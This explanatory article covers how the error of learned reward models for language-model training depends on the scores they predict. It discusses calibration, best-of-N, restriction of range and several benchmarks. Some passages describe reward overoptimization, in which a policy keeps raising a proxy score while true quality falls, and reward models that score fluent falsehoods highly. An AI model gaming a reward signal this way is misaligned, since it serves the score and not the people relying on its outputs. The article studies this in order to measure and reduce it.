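# How the error of learned reward models varies with the reward they predict

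## What does a reward model predict, and how can its error depend on the score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that predicts how much people will prefer that response. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgment, because asking people to judge every response during training would be far too slow and expensive. They train the language model to write responses that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

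A reward model's scores are predictions, and some of them are wrong. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that reward models seem to separate bad responses from acceptable ones fairly well but order the best responses poorly. If that is right, it matters because training pushes a language model towards the responses with the highest scores. But poor performance at the top can mean several different faults, and a reward model can have one without the others.

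### From comparisons to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline as the AI company Anthropic ran it. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. Each comparison consisted of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The researchers used tens of thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, which they call a "preference model", to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then used its scores to train a policy, the model that writes the responses.

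The link between comparisons and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points gives 88%, and four points gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made, by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons. Most preference tuning of language models works this way, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

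The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change any predicted preference, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 4 on a cooking question therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with a score of 3 on a tax question. A score is high only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

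The response people prefer is also not always the better one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model simplifies this by assuming that each response has one fixed utility, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out, and that people's choices vary around it. A score is meant to measure a response's true quality, which nobody observes directly, so experimenters substitute human judgment, a correctness check such as running a program against its tests, or another model. A reward model's measured error is always relative to one of these substitutes.

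### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N responses from a policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It involves no training. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which response is kept.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself by raising the probability of responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. This distance is measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over responses sampled from the new policy. The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to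 sum to one. If one response scores two points above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5. The size of a score difference therefore matters, unlike in best-of-N.

Best-of-N also moves away from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Tracking true quality during optimization requires a very large number of quality judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized policies against the small models and recorded both scores. The small model's score kept rising,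 while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimization, which means optimizing so hard that the score still improves while true quality stalls or declines. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that this differs from overfitting because the policy does get better at the task it was set, which is to score well, and the problem is the task itself. The gold setup is less realistic than using human judges because the gold model is itself a learned model with its own quirks, and its labels contain none of the disagreement found among people.

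### Three meanings of "error at a given score"

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. To measure it among high-scoring responses, one keeps only pairs in which both responses score above some threshold. Since the constant in the scores can differ between prompts, a single threshold on raw scores may select prompts with a high constant rather than good responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that accuracy does not reflect how far apart the two scores are. Accuracy also does not reflect how much worse the wrongly favored response is.

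A more literal notion of error is the gap between a response's score and its true quality. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward error as any response on which the two disagree. The gap is meaningful only if both quantities are on a common scale. Gao and colleagues put them on one by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and then rescaling them.

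The quality curve drops the scale and keeps the ranks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the responses to a prompt by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and write Q(u) for the average true quality of responses at rank u. A good reward model has a curve that rises all the way. The average quality that best-of-N delivers then follows exactly:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

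The weight is N·u^(N−1) because a response at rank u is selected only if the other N − 1 responses all score lower. As N grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. At N = 64, about half of it lies in the top 1% of scores.

The table shows the true quality of six invented responses to one prompt and the scores that three invented reward models give them, all on the same scale. The inflating model scores the good responses too high. The reversing model ranks the three best responses in reverse order. The leaky model's only mistake is giving a very high score to a fluent response whose content is false.

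| | True quality | Inflating model | Reversing model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Very good | 2.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Good | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Adequate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weak | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fluent but false | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3.2 |
| *Pairwise accuracy, three highest scores* | | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| *Average gap, three highest scores* | | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
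| *True quality of the top-scored response* | | 3.0 | 2.6 | −3.0 |
| *Pairwise accuracy, three truly best* | | 100% | 0% | 100% |

By the average gap, the inflating model is the worst of the three, yet its order is perfect and best-of-N loses nothing by using it. By pairwise accuracy among the highest scores, the reversing model is the worst, at 0%. Its quality curve does fall at the top, but only from 3.0 to 2.6, so someone who keeps its favorite response gives up very little. The leaky model beats it on pairwise accuracy and delivers the worst response available. (The reversing model's average gap of zero also hides two errors of 0.4 that cancel, which is a reason to look at individual gaps and not just their mean.)

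So the quality curve is the measure to trust for predicting how good the outputs selected by score will be, and the other two are at best indirect evidence about it. Gui and colleagues give a less contrived example from one of their simulations, in which best-of-N got worse as N grew even though the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

### Grouping by score and grouping by true quality

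The last row of the table shows that "the best responses" is also ambiguous. It can mean the responses with the highest scores or those with the highest true quality. The leaky model orders the three truly best responses perfectly but orders the three top-scored ones badly, because one of those is terrible.

The leaky model's mistake is both an error at high scores and a failure to spot bad behavior. It counts as the first if we group responses by score, because the fluent falsehood is in the high-score region, meaning the responses to a prompt that the reward model scores highest. It counts as the second if we group them by true quality, because the response is bad. Bai and colleagues found real cases of this kind. Their reward models strongly favored a fluent, subtly inaccurate explanation of American presidential elections over an honest admission of not knowing the answer. Researchers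 had written the inaccurate response by hand, so it probably looked unlike anything in the training data.

Some papers define high-reward responses by their true quality, and others by the score the reward model gives them. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses true quality when it describes the problem as an inability to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. One of the cases it analyzes mathematically, the reversing model, takes the top slice of responses by gold reward and reverses the scores inside it. Both definitions then pick out the same responses, and no bad response enters the top slice. Gui and colleagues group by score, so their curve combines errors in ranking good responses with errors from giving bad responses high scores.

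Optimization selects responses by their score, so grouping errors by score is the natural way to judge whether optimization will cause harm. Grouping errors by true quality is better for deciding how to fix the reward model. A model that confuses great responses with excellent ones needs training data with finer judgments about good responses, while a model that gives high scores to bad responses needs more examples of those responses.

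Suppose we sample many responses to one prompt from a policy and rank them by score. The claim under examination is that low-scoring responses really are worse than the rest, so the reward model usually orders a pair correctly when one response scores low and the other scores in the middle or above. Within the high-score region, say the top 10% or the top 1%, the claim is that pairwise accuracy drops towards 50% and the quality curve flattens or turns down. Further optimization is wasted effort if the curve is flat and does damage if it falls. A curve that kept climbing through the top 1% would count against the claim.

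Even if a reward model were equally noisy everywhere, it would be somewhat more accurate at telling bad outputs from acceptable ones than at ordering the best outputs, because the best outputs lie closer together. A fair comparison would measure how accurately the model orders outputs within the best tenth and within the worst tenth.

Two responses may also be equally good, in which case neither should score higher. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several equally correct answers. One widely used reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8. Scoring Farah below Sock is an error because it ranks a correct answer below a wrong one, while scoring him below Djokovic is a different kind of error because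 both answers are equally good. A definition of accuracy that requires equal scores for equally good responses will count this second kind, but many benchmarks never test for it because they assume that one response is always better.

### Good calibration with poor ordering at the top

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people agree with it. For example, among pairs where it predicts 73%, people choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues tested this by grouping held-out pairs by score difference and comparing the accuracy at each difference with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the formula very well. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary users' conversations, reports an average mismatch of under 3 percentage points after using half of the test pairs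 to fit the conversion from score difference to probability.

Even a well-calibrated reward model may be unreliable at ranking its highest-scored responses. Suppose the ten best-scored responses all lie within 0.1 points of one another. For any pair of them, the model then predicts at most a 52.5% chance that people will prefer the higher-scored response. If people agree with the model's order 52% of the time, its calibration on these pairs is nearly perfect, but its order is only slightly better than chance.

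Averaging can also hide miscalibration. For pairs whose scores differ by one point, the formula predicts 73.1% accuracy. If nine tenths of these pairs come from the low and middle score range, with an accuracy of 75%, and one tenth come from the high-score region, with an accuracy of 56%, the overall accuracy is still 73.1%. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the term grouping loss for the general problem, in which cases share a confidence level but differ in their true probabilities. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates it with coins. A calibrated predictor may give heads a 50% probability because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails. Similarly, when a reward model gives two top responses nearly equal scores, people may be evenly split between them, or the model may be unable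 to tell which one people prefer.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compared reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built mostly on picking the best of four responses, and found that better-calibrated models were usually more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. Both measures were averaged over the whole benchmark, so the result doesn't show how calibrated or accurate a model is at the top of its score range.

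Bai and colleagues were confident only about responses like those in the training data and scores within the range they had tested. They also noted that score differences may not add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two points, the implied four-point lead of A over C can overstate how often people prefer A to C, even if both two-point leads are well calibrated. A policy whose score rises far above its starting point relies on sums of this kind.

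The calibration plot sorts pairs by score difference, so it cannot show that reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, although the paper elsewhere cites it as evidence that they do. The paper's other plot comes closer to showing this. It measures accuracy among pairs in which both responses score above a threshold, and accuracy falls as the threshold rises. The paper gives three possible reasons: good responses may be harder to judge, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last of these would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model.

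## How accurate are reward models on good responses compared with bad ones?

The earliest evidence that reward models do worse on good responses comes from Bai and colleagues, who found that reward models agree with crowdworkers less often as the minimum score required of both responses rises. The drop appears in reward models of several sizes, but the paper shows it only in an appendix plot and gives no numbers in the text.

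To compare the models, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that all had the same average on held-out data. This makes the models comparable but doesn't remove differences between prompts, so a high threshold may simply select easy requests that both responses handled well. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) illustrates how much prompts can matter, using a model that scores attempted fixes for real software bugs. The average score for a bug's fixes had a correlation of 0.59 with the share that worked. A working fix scored higher than a failing one 79% of the time when the two could come from different bugs, and 75% of the time when both came from the same bug. Part of the model's apparent skill at judging fixes therefore came from recognizing easy bugs.

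Anthropic's researchers also did not report accuracy for pairs in which both responses scored *below* a threshold, so it's impossible to tell whether high scores cause the drop in accuracy or whether any narrow range of scores would produce it.

### 74%, 70% and 67%

In the same paper, Anthropic also reports its reward model's accuracy on comparisons collected in three stages. In the first stage, an early language model wrote the responses (about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons). In the second, the researchers used best-of-N, usually with N = 16, to pick which responses the crowdworkers saw (52,000). In the third, policies already trained by reinforcement learning wrote the responses (22,000). The final reward model, trained on all three sets, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the first set, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

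The responses improved from stage to stage. Crowdworkers preferred the later policies in direct comparisons, and the reward model also scored the later responses higher, though its scores alone would be circular evidence. Bai and colleagues interpret the three figures as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

Is the fall larger than chance would produce? The researchers usually held out 5% of their data for testing. If they did so here, the third set supplied about 1,100 test comparisons and its accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. The drop of seven points from first to last is then well outside the noise, while the step from 70% to 67% might not be. (Several comparisons come from each conversation, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

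The bigger difficulty is that other things changed along with response quality. The reward model had the least training data from the third set. The crowdworkers changed over the months of collection, and the researchers suspected that experienced ones moved on to more esoteric conversations. In the last stage, several snapshots of similar policies often wrote the responses, so the two being compared may have been more alike. Any of these could lower accuracy even if the responses were no better.

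Anthropic's filtering of the comparisons has the opposite effect. Crowdworkers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and Anthropic discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference. That removed the closest calls, which are probably most common when both responses are good. If those comparisons had been kept, I would expect all three figures to be lower, with the third falling the most.

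### Strong and weak preferences

Accuracy also depends on how much better one response is than the other. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. It defines the strength of a preference as how much higher these models scored the chosen response than the rejected one, on average. The stronger the preference, the more often the original label agreed with a label from GPT-4.

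This result concerns the gap between two responses. It bears on good responses only indirectly, because the gap between two good responses tends to be small. For one comparison, the ten models on average scored the rejected response 5.86 points above the chosen one, with a standard deviation among the models of only 0.75, probably because the label was wrong. Ordinary accuracy figures count each such comparison as an error by the reward model, so if people mislabel close pairs more often, measured accuracy on good responses will fall even where the reward model is right.

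### Rubric scores on stronger and weaker writing

Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of rubric-based scores on responses from a stronger and a weaker model. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked which ones a response met. The score was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 also judged which response in a pair was really better.

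The rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the stronger model, and 66.2% of pairs written by Qwen3-8B-Base, the weaker version from which the policies were trained. Both figures come from 1,000 prompts.

The researchers counted every tie as an error, so the 40.3% figure doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin flip. Ties are common with rubrics, since two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria. Suppose the rubrics picked the right response in 80% of the pairs they did not tie, for both models. If 17% of the weaker model's pairs and 50% of the stronger model's pairs were ties, accuracy would be 66.4% and 40%, very close to the published figures. Breaking those ties at random would raise accuracy to about 75% and 65%, shrinking the gap from 26 points to 10. The paper doesn't report how many pairs tied, and the true split could be quite different.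 But the result reflects a lack of criteria that separate the responses at least as much as it reflects rubrics scoring the wrong response higher.

The two groups are also only a rough proxy for high and low quality, because responses are grouped by the model that wrote them. The groups do differ considerably in average quality. When GPT-4.1 compared the two models' responses directly, it preferred the weaker model's only 4% to 11% of the time, depending on the kind of prompt. But two responses from the stronger model to a hard prompt may both be poor.

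The result suggests that trouble with good responses is not limited to preference-trained models, because these rubrics were not trained on preference comparisons. For the same reason, it isn't evidence about what such training does. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting the rubrics after looking at strong responses, which is consistent with the original criteria being too coarse.

### Equally good answers

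The best reward models agree with the reference answers 94% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test. The best score on its harder successor, RewardBench 2, is 84%. Viswanathan and colleagues, who quote these figures, argue that the models have a weakness the figures don't show, because the tests mostly measure whether a model scores a good response above a bad one. They propose two measures to replace accuracy.

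*Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. A model with low specificity is *oversensitive*. Scores are continuous and almost never match exactly, so both measures use a tolerance. Two scores count as equal if they differ by less than the tolerance, and the better response counts as scoring higher only if it does so by more than the tolerance.

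Discriminative ability and specificity differed widely on a question about Wimbledon winners, for which a reward model called Skywork V1 scored six correct names and two wrong ones. With a tolerance of three points, its discriminative ability was 83.3%, because it succeeded on ten of the twelve pairs of a correct and a wrong name. Both failures involved Robert Farah. Its specificity was only 25%. Novak Djokovic scored 18 points above Farah, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from that lead that people would choose Djokovic about 66 million times for every time they chose Farah.

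Whether that is an error depends on what the score is for. A reward model is trained to predict preferences, and many people may well prefer the famous singles champion to a doubles player they haven't heard of. Viswanathan and colleagues regard such preferences as artefacts of context or bias, since both names answer the question. Even if the preferences are legitimate, odds of 66 million to one are hard to defend as a forecast of anybody's choices.

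*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) gives a less extreme example, in which a reward model scored "Color cinematography" at 7.719 and the equivalent answer "Color motion-picture photography" at 7.469. That gap predicts that the first answer would be preferred only 56% of the time. The paper's concern is a training method that treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a batch as a chosen and a rejected response. Applied to these two answers, the method would train the reward model to widen a gap that should not exist.

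For a larger test, Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Its 102 prompts, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, each have one or more correct answers and several wrong ones. The subset's own scoring has two parts. The first is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The table gives both parts and the two new measures for four reward models.

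| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers above all wrong ones | Gap to wrong answers larger than spread of correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

The reward model Skywork V1 scored all the correct answers above the wrong ones for 99% of prompts. But for about half of the prompts, its scores for equally correct answers varied by at least as much as the gap between those scores and the nearest wrong answer's score.

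The specificity figures depend on the tolerance, which here is a tenth of the spread of scores for each prompt. At zero tolerance, nearly any continuous score would have a specificity near zero. The researchers chose a tenth because it gave the unmodified reward models their best results in most settings, so they did not choose it to make those models look worse. More importantly, the calculation treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad and includes pairs of them. A low specificity can therefore come partly from uneven scores among bad answers, some of which may really be worse than others. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it measures the spread among correct answers only.

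### Why high benchmark scores are compatible with poor ordering at the top

Most of RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the one correct response out of four. The other three contain a factual error, break an instruction, get the mathematics wrong, handle a safety question badly or stray from the topic. A model can score well on these questions without being able to rank two correct responses, because each question has only one.

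The Ties subset is the exception, but it has little influence on the overall score. Malik and colleagues average six domains with equal weight, so Ties makes up one sixth of the total. (Viswanathan and colleagues put its share at one sixteenth, which doesn't match that description.) Within Ties, the part that measures the spread of scores among correct answers has a weight of 40%, so a model that failed it on every prompt and was perfect everywhere else would still score about 93% overall. Even this part tests only whether equally good answers get similar scores, and nothing in the benchmark tests whether an excellent answer scores above a good one.

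A simple model from Viswanathan and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank better responses above worse ones every time and still give equally good responses different scores. In it, true quality comes in whole steps, and a response's score is its quality plus a uniformly distributed error of up to half a step in either direction. A response one step better than another always scores higher, so pairwise accuracy is 100% on a benchmark of such pairs. But only 19% of equally good pairs get scores within a tenth of a step of each other.

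The same arithmetic applies to small differences in quality, which their model leaves out. If one response is better than another by a tenth of a step, the errors are much larger than the difference, and the better response scores higher only about 60% of the time. So a reward model with the same errors in both cases can be perfect on coarse differences and little better than guessing on fine ones.

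This probably explains most of why scores of 94% and 84% can occur alongside poor ordering of good answers. In this model, two bad responses that differ by a tenth of a step are just as hard to order as two good ones, so there is not yet a reason to think that good responses are inherently harder to order.

### Choosing among competent responses

Another way to study good responses is to leave out the bad ones. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had several leading language models answer each request in four styles that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. They checked that the answers to mathematics and coding tasks were correct. They then had a model rewrite the request for each answer, aiming to make that answer the only suitable one of the four. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery was paired with a request for a precise legal definition,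 and a chatty one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

Of the 24 reward models tested, the best at comparing pairs ranked the suitable answer above an unsuitable one 69.97% of the time. A different model was best at picking the suitable answer out of all four, but it succeeded only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 85% on the five RewardBench 2 domains where a model must pick the one correct response out of four. It scored only 46.6% on RMGAP, which has the same format, because choosing among four competent responses was far harder.

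But it is less clear that the quality of the responses made the test harder. The three unsuitable answers are well written, but they don't give the user what the new request asks for, so in that sense they are bad responses. A reward model that is not sensitive enough to the details of a request would fail this test even if it could order good responses well in other respects. RewardBench 2 offers some sign of this, since the same model's lowest score there, 66.3%, was for checking whether responses follow precise instructions. RMGAP also relies on language models to decide which answer suits which request, although a fifth of the material was inspected by hand. It provides good evidence that reward models have difficulty choosing among competent texts, but weaker evidence that the difficulty grows as responses improve.

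### Mistakes by stronger models

When answers can be checked, researchers can keep the distinction between correct and incorrect fixed while varying the capability of the model that wrote the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 language models, each of which both answered questions and judged answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question, the judges assessed eight answers from each model, half of them correct where possible.

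As the models writing the answers became stronger, the judges accepted correct answers slightly more often but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which could change a judge's accuracy by changing the mix of answers. The experiment balanced correct and wrong answers, so the judges caught fewer mistakes because the mistakes had become harder to spot.

These judges were language models prompted to reason about an answer and declare it correct or incorrect, so the result may not apply to reward models. Iyengar's work suggests that it applies only in part. On three coding benchmarks, wrong answers from more capable models were also more likely to pass, but for verifiers that produce a score, this was due to where the pass mark was set. If a stronger model's answers all score higher, right and wrong alike, more of the wrong ones clear a fixed pass mark even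 though the answers are ranked no less accurately. Best-of-N uses no pass mark, so it would not be affected. This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that reward models generally become less accurate as responses improve.

A reward model that usually scores correct answers above incorrect ones can still be unreliable at its highest scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions and point out that their spreads matter as well as their averages. In an invented example, half the answers are correct and both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and incorrect ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A correct answer then outscores an incorrect one 90%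 of the time, but among answers scoring above 3.5, about the top 0.6%, roughly seven in eight are wrong.

An ordinary accuracy figure would not reveal this. Gui and colleagues looked at real reward models on public sets of checkable answers and found that quality seldom fell among the highest-scored answers. All the clear cases where it did were in code generation.

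## Would accuracy fall among top-scored responses even if the noise were the same everywhere?

Yes, a reward model whose errors are equally large on every kind of response will still order a smaller share of pairs correctly among its top-scored responses than among all responses. The same is true among its lowest-scored responses. Two statistical effects, restriction of range and regression toward the mean, cause this even if good responses are no harder to score than others.

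### Responses that are close together

A measure looks worse on a sample that covers only a narrow band of quality than on a varied one, because the differences within the band are small compared with the measure's errors. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) demonstrates this effect, called restriction of range, with automatic measures of audio quality. Their correlation with listeners' ratings was lower within separate quality bands than across the whole sample.

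When human choices serve as the labels, even a perfect reward model becomes less accurate as the true gap between responses shrinks. A model that always picks the better response agrees with 88% of the labels at a gap of 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, but with only 55% at a gap of 0.2, and no amount of training can raise that figure. Accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons fell from 74% to 67% as the responses improved. A perfect model would show the same fall if every gap had shrunk only from about 1.05 points to 0.71.

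As expected, the speech-quality reward models in *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang et al., 2025) all did very well on recordings that listeners had rated far apart and struggled when the ratings were close.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, studied language models that judge which of two texts is better. They showed each pair in both orders and checked whether the verdict stayed the same. On school texts that teachers had ranked by readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs with the largest gaps in readability and 66% of those with the smallest. They also point out that gaps are smaller when responses are uniformly weak, just as they are when responses are uniformly strong.

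They mainly argue that mistakes on close pairs do little harm. Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, a judge's consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well it recovered the human ranking. For consistency on close pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be chance with so few data points. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N, although finding the best response is a different task from recovering a ranking of 200 texts. Choosing the worse of two responses that differ by 0.2 points loses only 0.2 points.

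### A reward model with constant noise

Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is true quality plus an independent standard normal error. The error is then equally large, on average, for terrible and excellent responses.

A response that scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5. A score of 3 can come from an outstanding response with almost no error or from a good response with a large positive error, and there are many more good responses than outstanding ones. By the same reasoning, a response that scores −3 has an expected quality of −1.5. This effect is called regression toward the mean, and it means that responses with extreme scores are usually less extreme in quality.

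The same shrinkage applies to gaps between scores. If one response scores g points higher than another, the expected difference in their true quality is g/2, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the higher-scored response is better is therefore Φ(g/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a gap of one point this is 69%, whether the two responses score near 4 or near −4. Accuracy within any group of responses depends only on how far apart their scores are.

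| Pairs in which both responses are in | Share ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| the whole range of scores | 75% |
| the top half | 67% |
| the top tenth | 61.5% |
| the top hundredth | 59% |
| the middle tenth | 52% |
| the bottom tenth | 61.5% |

In the first four rows, accuracy falls steadily as the threshold rises, much as Anthropic's researchers found. This doesn't mean that the model has particular trouble with good responses, because the last row shows it doing equally badly at the bottom. It does worst in the middle, where a normal distribution puts a tenth of the responses in a band about 0.36 points wide. Comparing the top tenth with the middle tenth would therefore not be a fair test either, because with constant noise the model would look *better* at the top.

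These figures depend on the assumed normal distributions. If good responses were clustered near a maximum quality while bad ones varied widely, constant noise would produce lower accuracy at the top than at the bottom. That seems a realistic possibility for language models, because an answer can usually go wrong in many more ways than it can be excellent.

### Artefact or real deficit?

Bai and colleagues gave three reasons for the fall in their threshold plot. One of them, the similarity of high scores, is the artefact just described. Another, a shortage of very good responses in the training data, would be a real deficit, because it would make the reward model's errors larger at the top, and adding such responses could reduce them. The remaining reason, that good responses are harder to judge, could be either. It is a real deficit if the reward model makes more mistakes on pairs of good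 responses than on pairs of bad ones with the same true gap in quality. If good responses are harder to tell apart only because they differ less, the cause is again restriction of range.

For pairs above each threshold, researchers could compare actual accuracy with the accuracy that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the score gaps. Accuracy below the prediction would show that the model is overconfident about good responses. But a match would not rule out larger errors on top responses, since even a well-calibrated model may give them similar scores only because it cannot distinguish them. To rule that out, researchers need a measure of the true gaps that doesn't come from the reward model.

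### The matched-gap test

Comparing pairs of responses within the top, middle and bottom of the quality range, all with the same true gap in quality, would settle the question. If the noise is constant, the reward model should order the pairs correctly equally often at all three levels. If its accuracy is lower at the top, the model really is worse there, and the size of the difference would show how much of the fall in the threshold plot is not caused by restriction of range.

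To test whether the noise is the same everywhere, researchers would have to group pairs by true quality. If they group pairs by score, accuracy can fall among the top-scored pairs even when the noise is constant and the true gaps match. In the constant-noise example, the reward model correctly orders 76% of all pairs whose true quality differs by exactly 1, but only about 64% of such pairs in which both responses score in the top tenth. The weaker response needed a larger positive error to reach the top tenth, and that error offsets part of the difference in quality.

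Researchers could estimate the true gaps from human judgments. If 70% of a large group of people prefer one response to another, the gap is about 0.85 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so researchers could collect pairs with a 70% split at each level. This is expensive because estimating the split for a single pair with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes more than 80 judgments, and preference datasets often have only one per pair. This method also treats people's choices as the standard, so if people overlook real differences between excellent responses, those differences will count as small gaps.

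*AIR* (2025) used a similar design to study which pairs are useful for training. It compared pairs with similar score margins but different overall scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Language models trained on the high-scoring pairs did better than models trained on the low-scoring pairs, by 9.35 points across its benchmarks. This result doesn't show how accurately a reward model orders the pairs.

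### The nearest existing evidence

No published study appears to have run the matched-gap test on reward models. The closest work is on automatic metrics for summaries and translations, most of which score a text by comparing it with a human-written one.

Maxime Peyrard concluded in 2019 that automatic measures of summary quality disagree strongly about which high-scoring summaries are best. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis, then divided each document's range of scores into three bands of equal width. Two common measures, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, had a rank correlation of 0.66 over all the summaries in one dataset. The correlation was 0.24 within the bottom band, 0.38 within the middle band and 0.33 within the top band. Peyrard had only cut off the low scores, as Anthropic's threshold did, so he could not see that agreement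 was just as poor at the bottom.

One exception was a second dataset, of news articles, on which ROUGE-1 and MoverScore agreed least at the top (0.23, against 0.35 at the bottom and 0.40 in the middle). The study is also limited as evidence about reward models, because it tests whether automatic measures agree with each other rather than with people, and because bands of equal width may not contain equal true gaps. Still, it is the best available demonstration that an apparent decline at the top can mostly disappear when the top is compared with the bottom.

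Research on machine translation went through a similar but less conclusive correction. Organizers of an annual translation competition had found that automatic measures agreed well with human ratings across all the competing systems, but much less well across the best few. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, replaced the shrinking group of top systems with a fixed-size window that moved from the worst systems to the best, and found no consistent trend in agreement as quality rose. However, most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems, so the correlations were very unstable. For German to English, two measures agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth, but put the top four in exactly the reverse of the human order.

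*Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024), a later study with more systems, found a decline more often. It used windows of up to 40 systems, and each measure became clearly less accurate as quality rose in at least seven language pairs. In the other pairs the trend was flat or upward. The quality gaps between systems can vary even when the number of systems in a window is fixed, so accuracy could have declined because the better systems were closer in quality. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that automatic measures are least sensitive when quality is high and the alternatives vary little. Those two conditions often occur together, so a test is needed that separates them.

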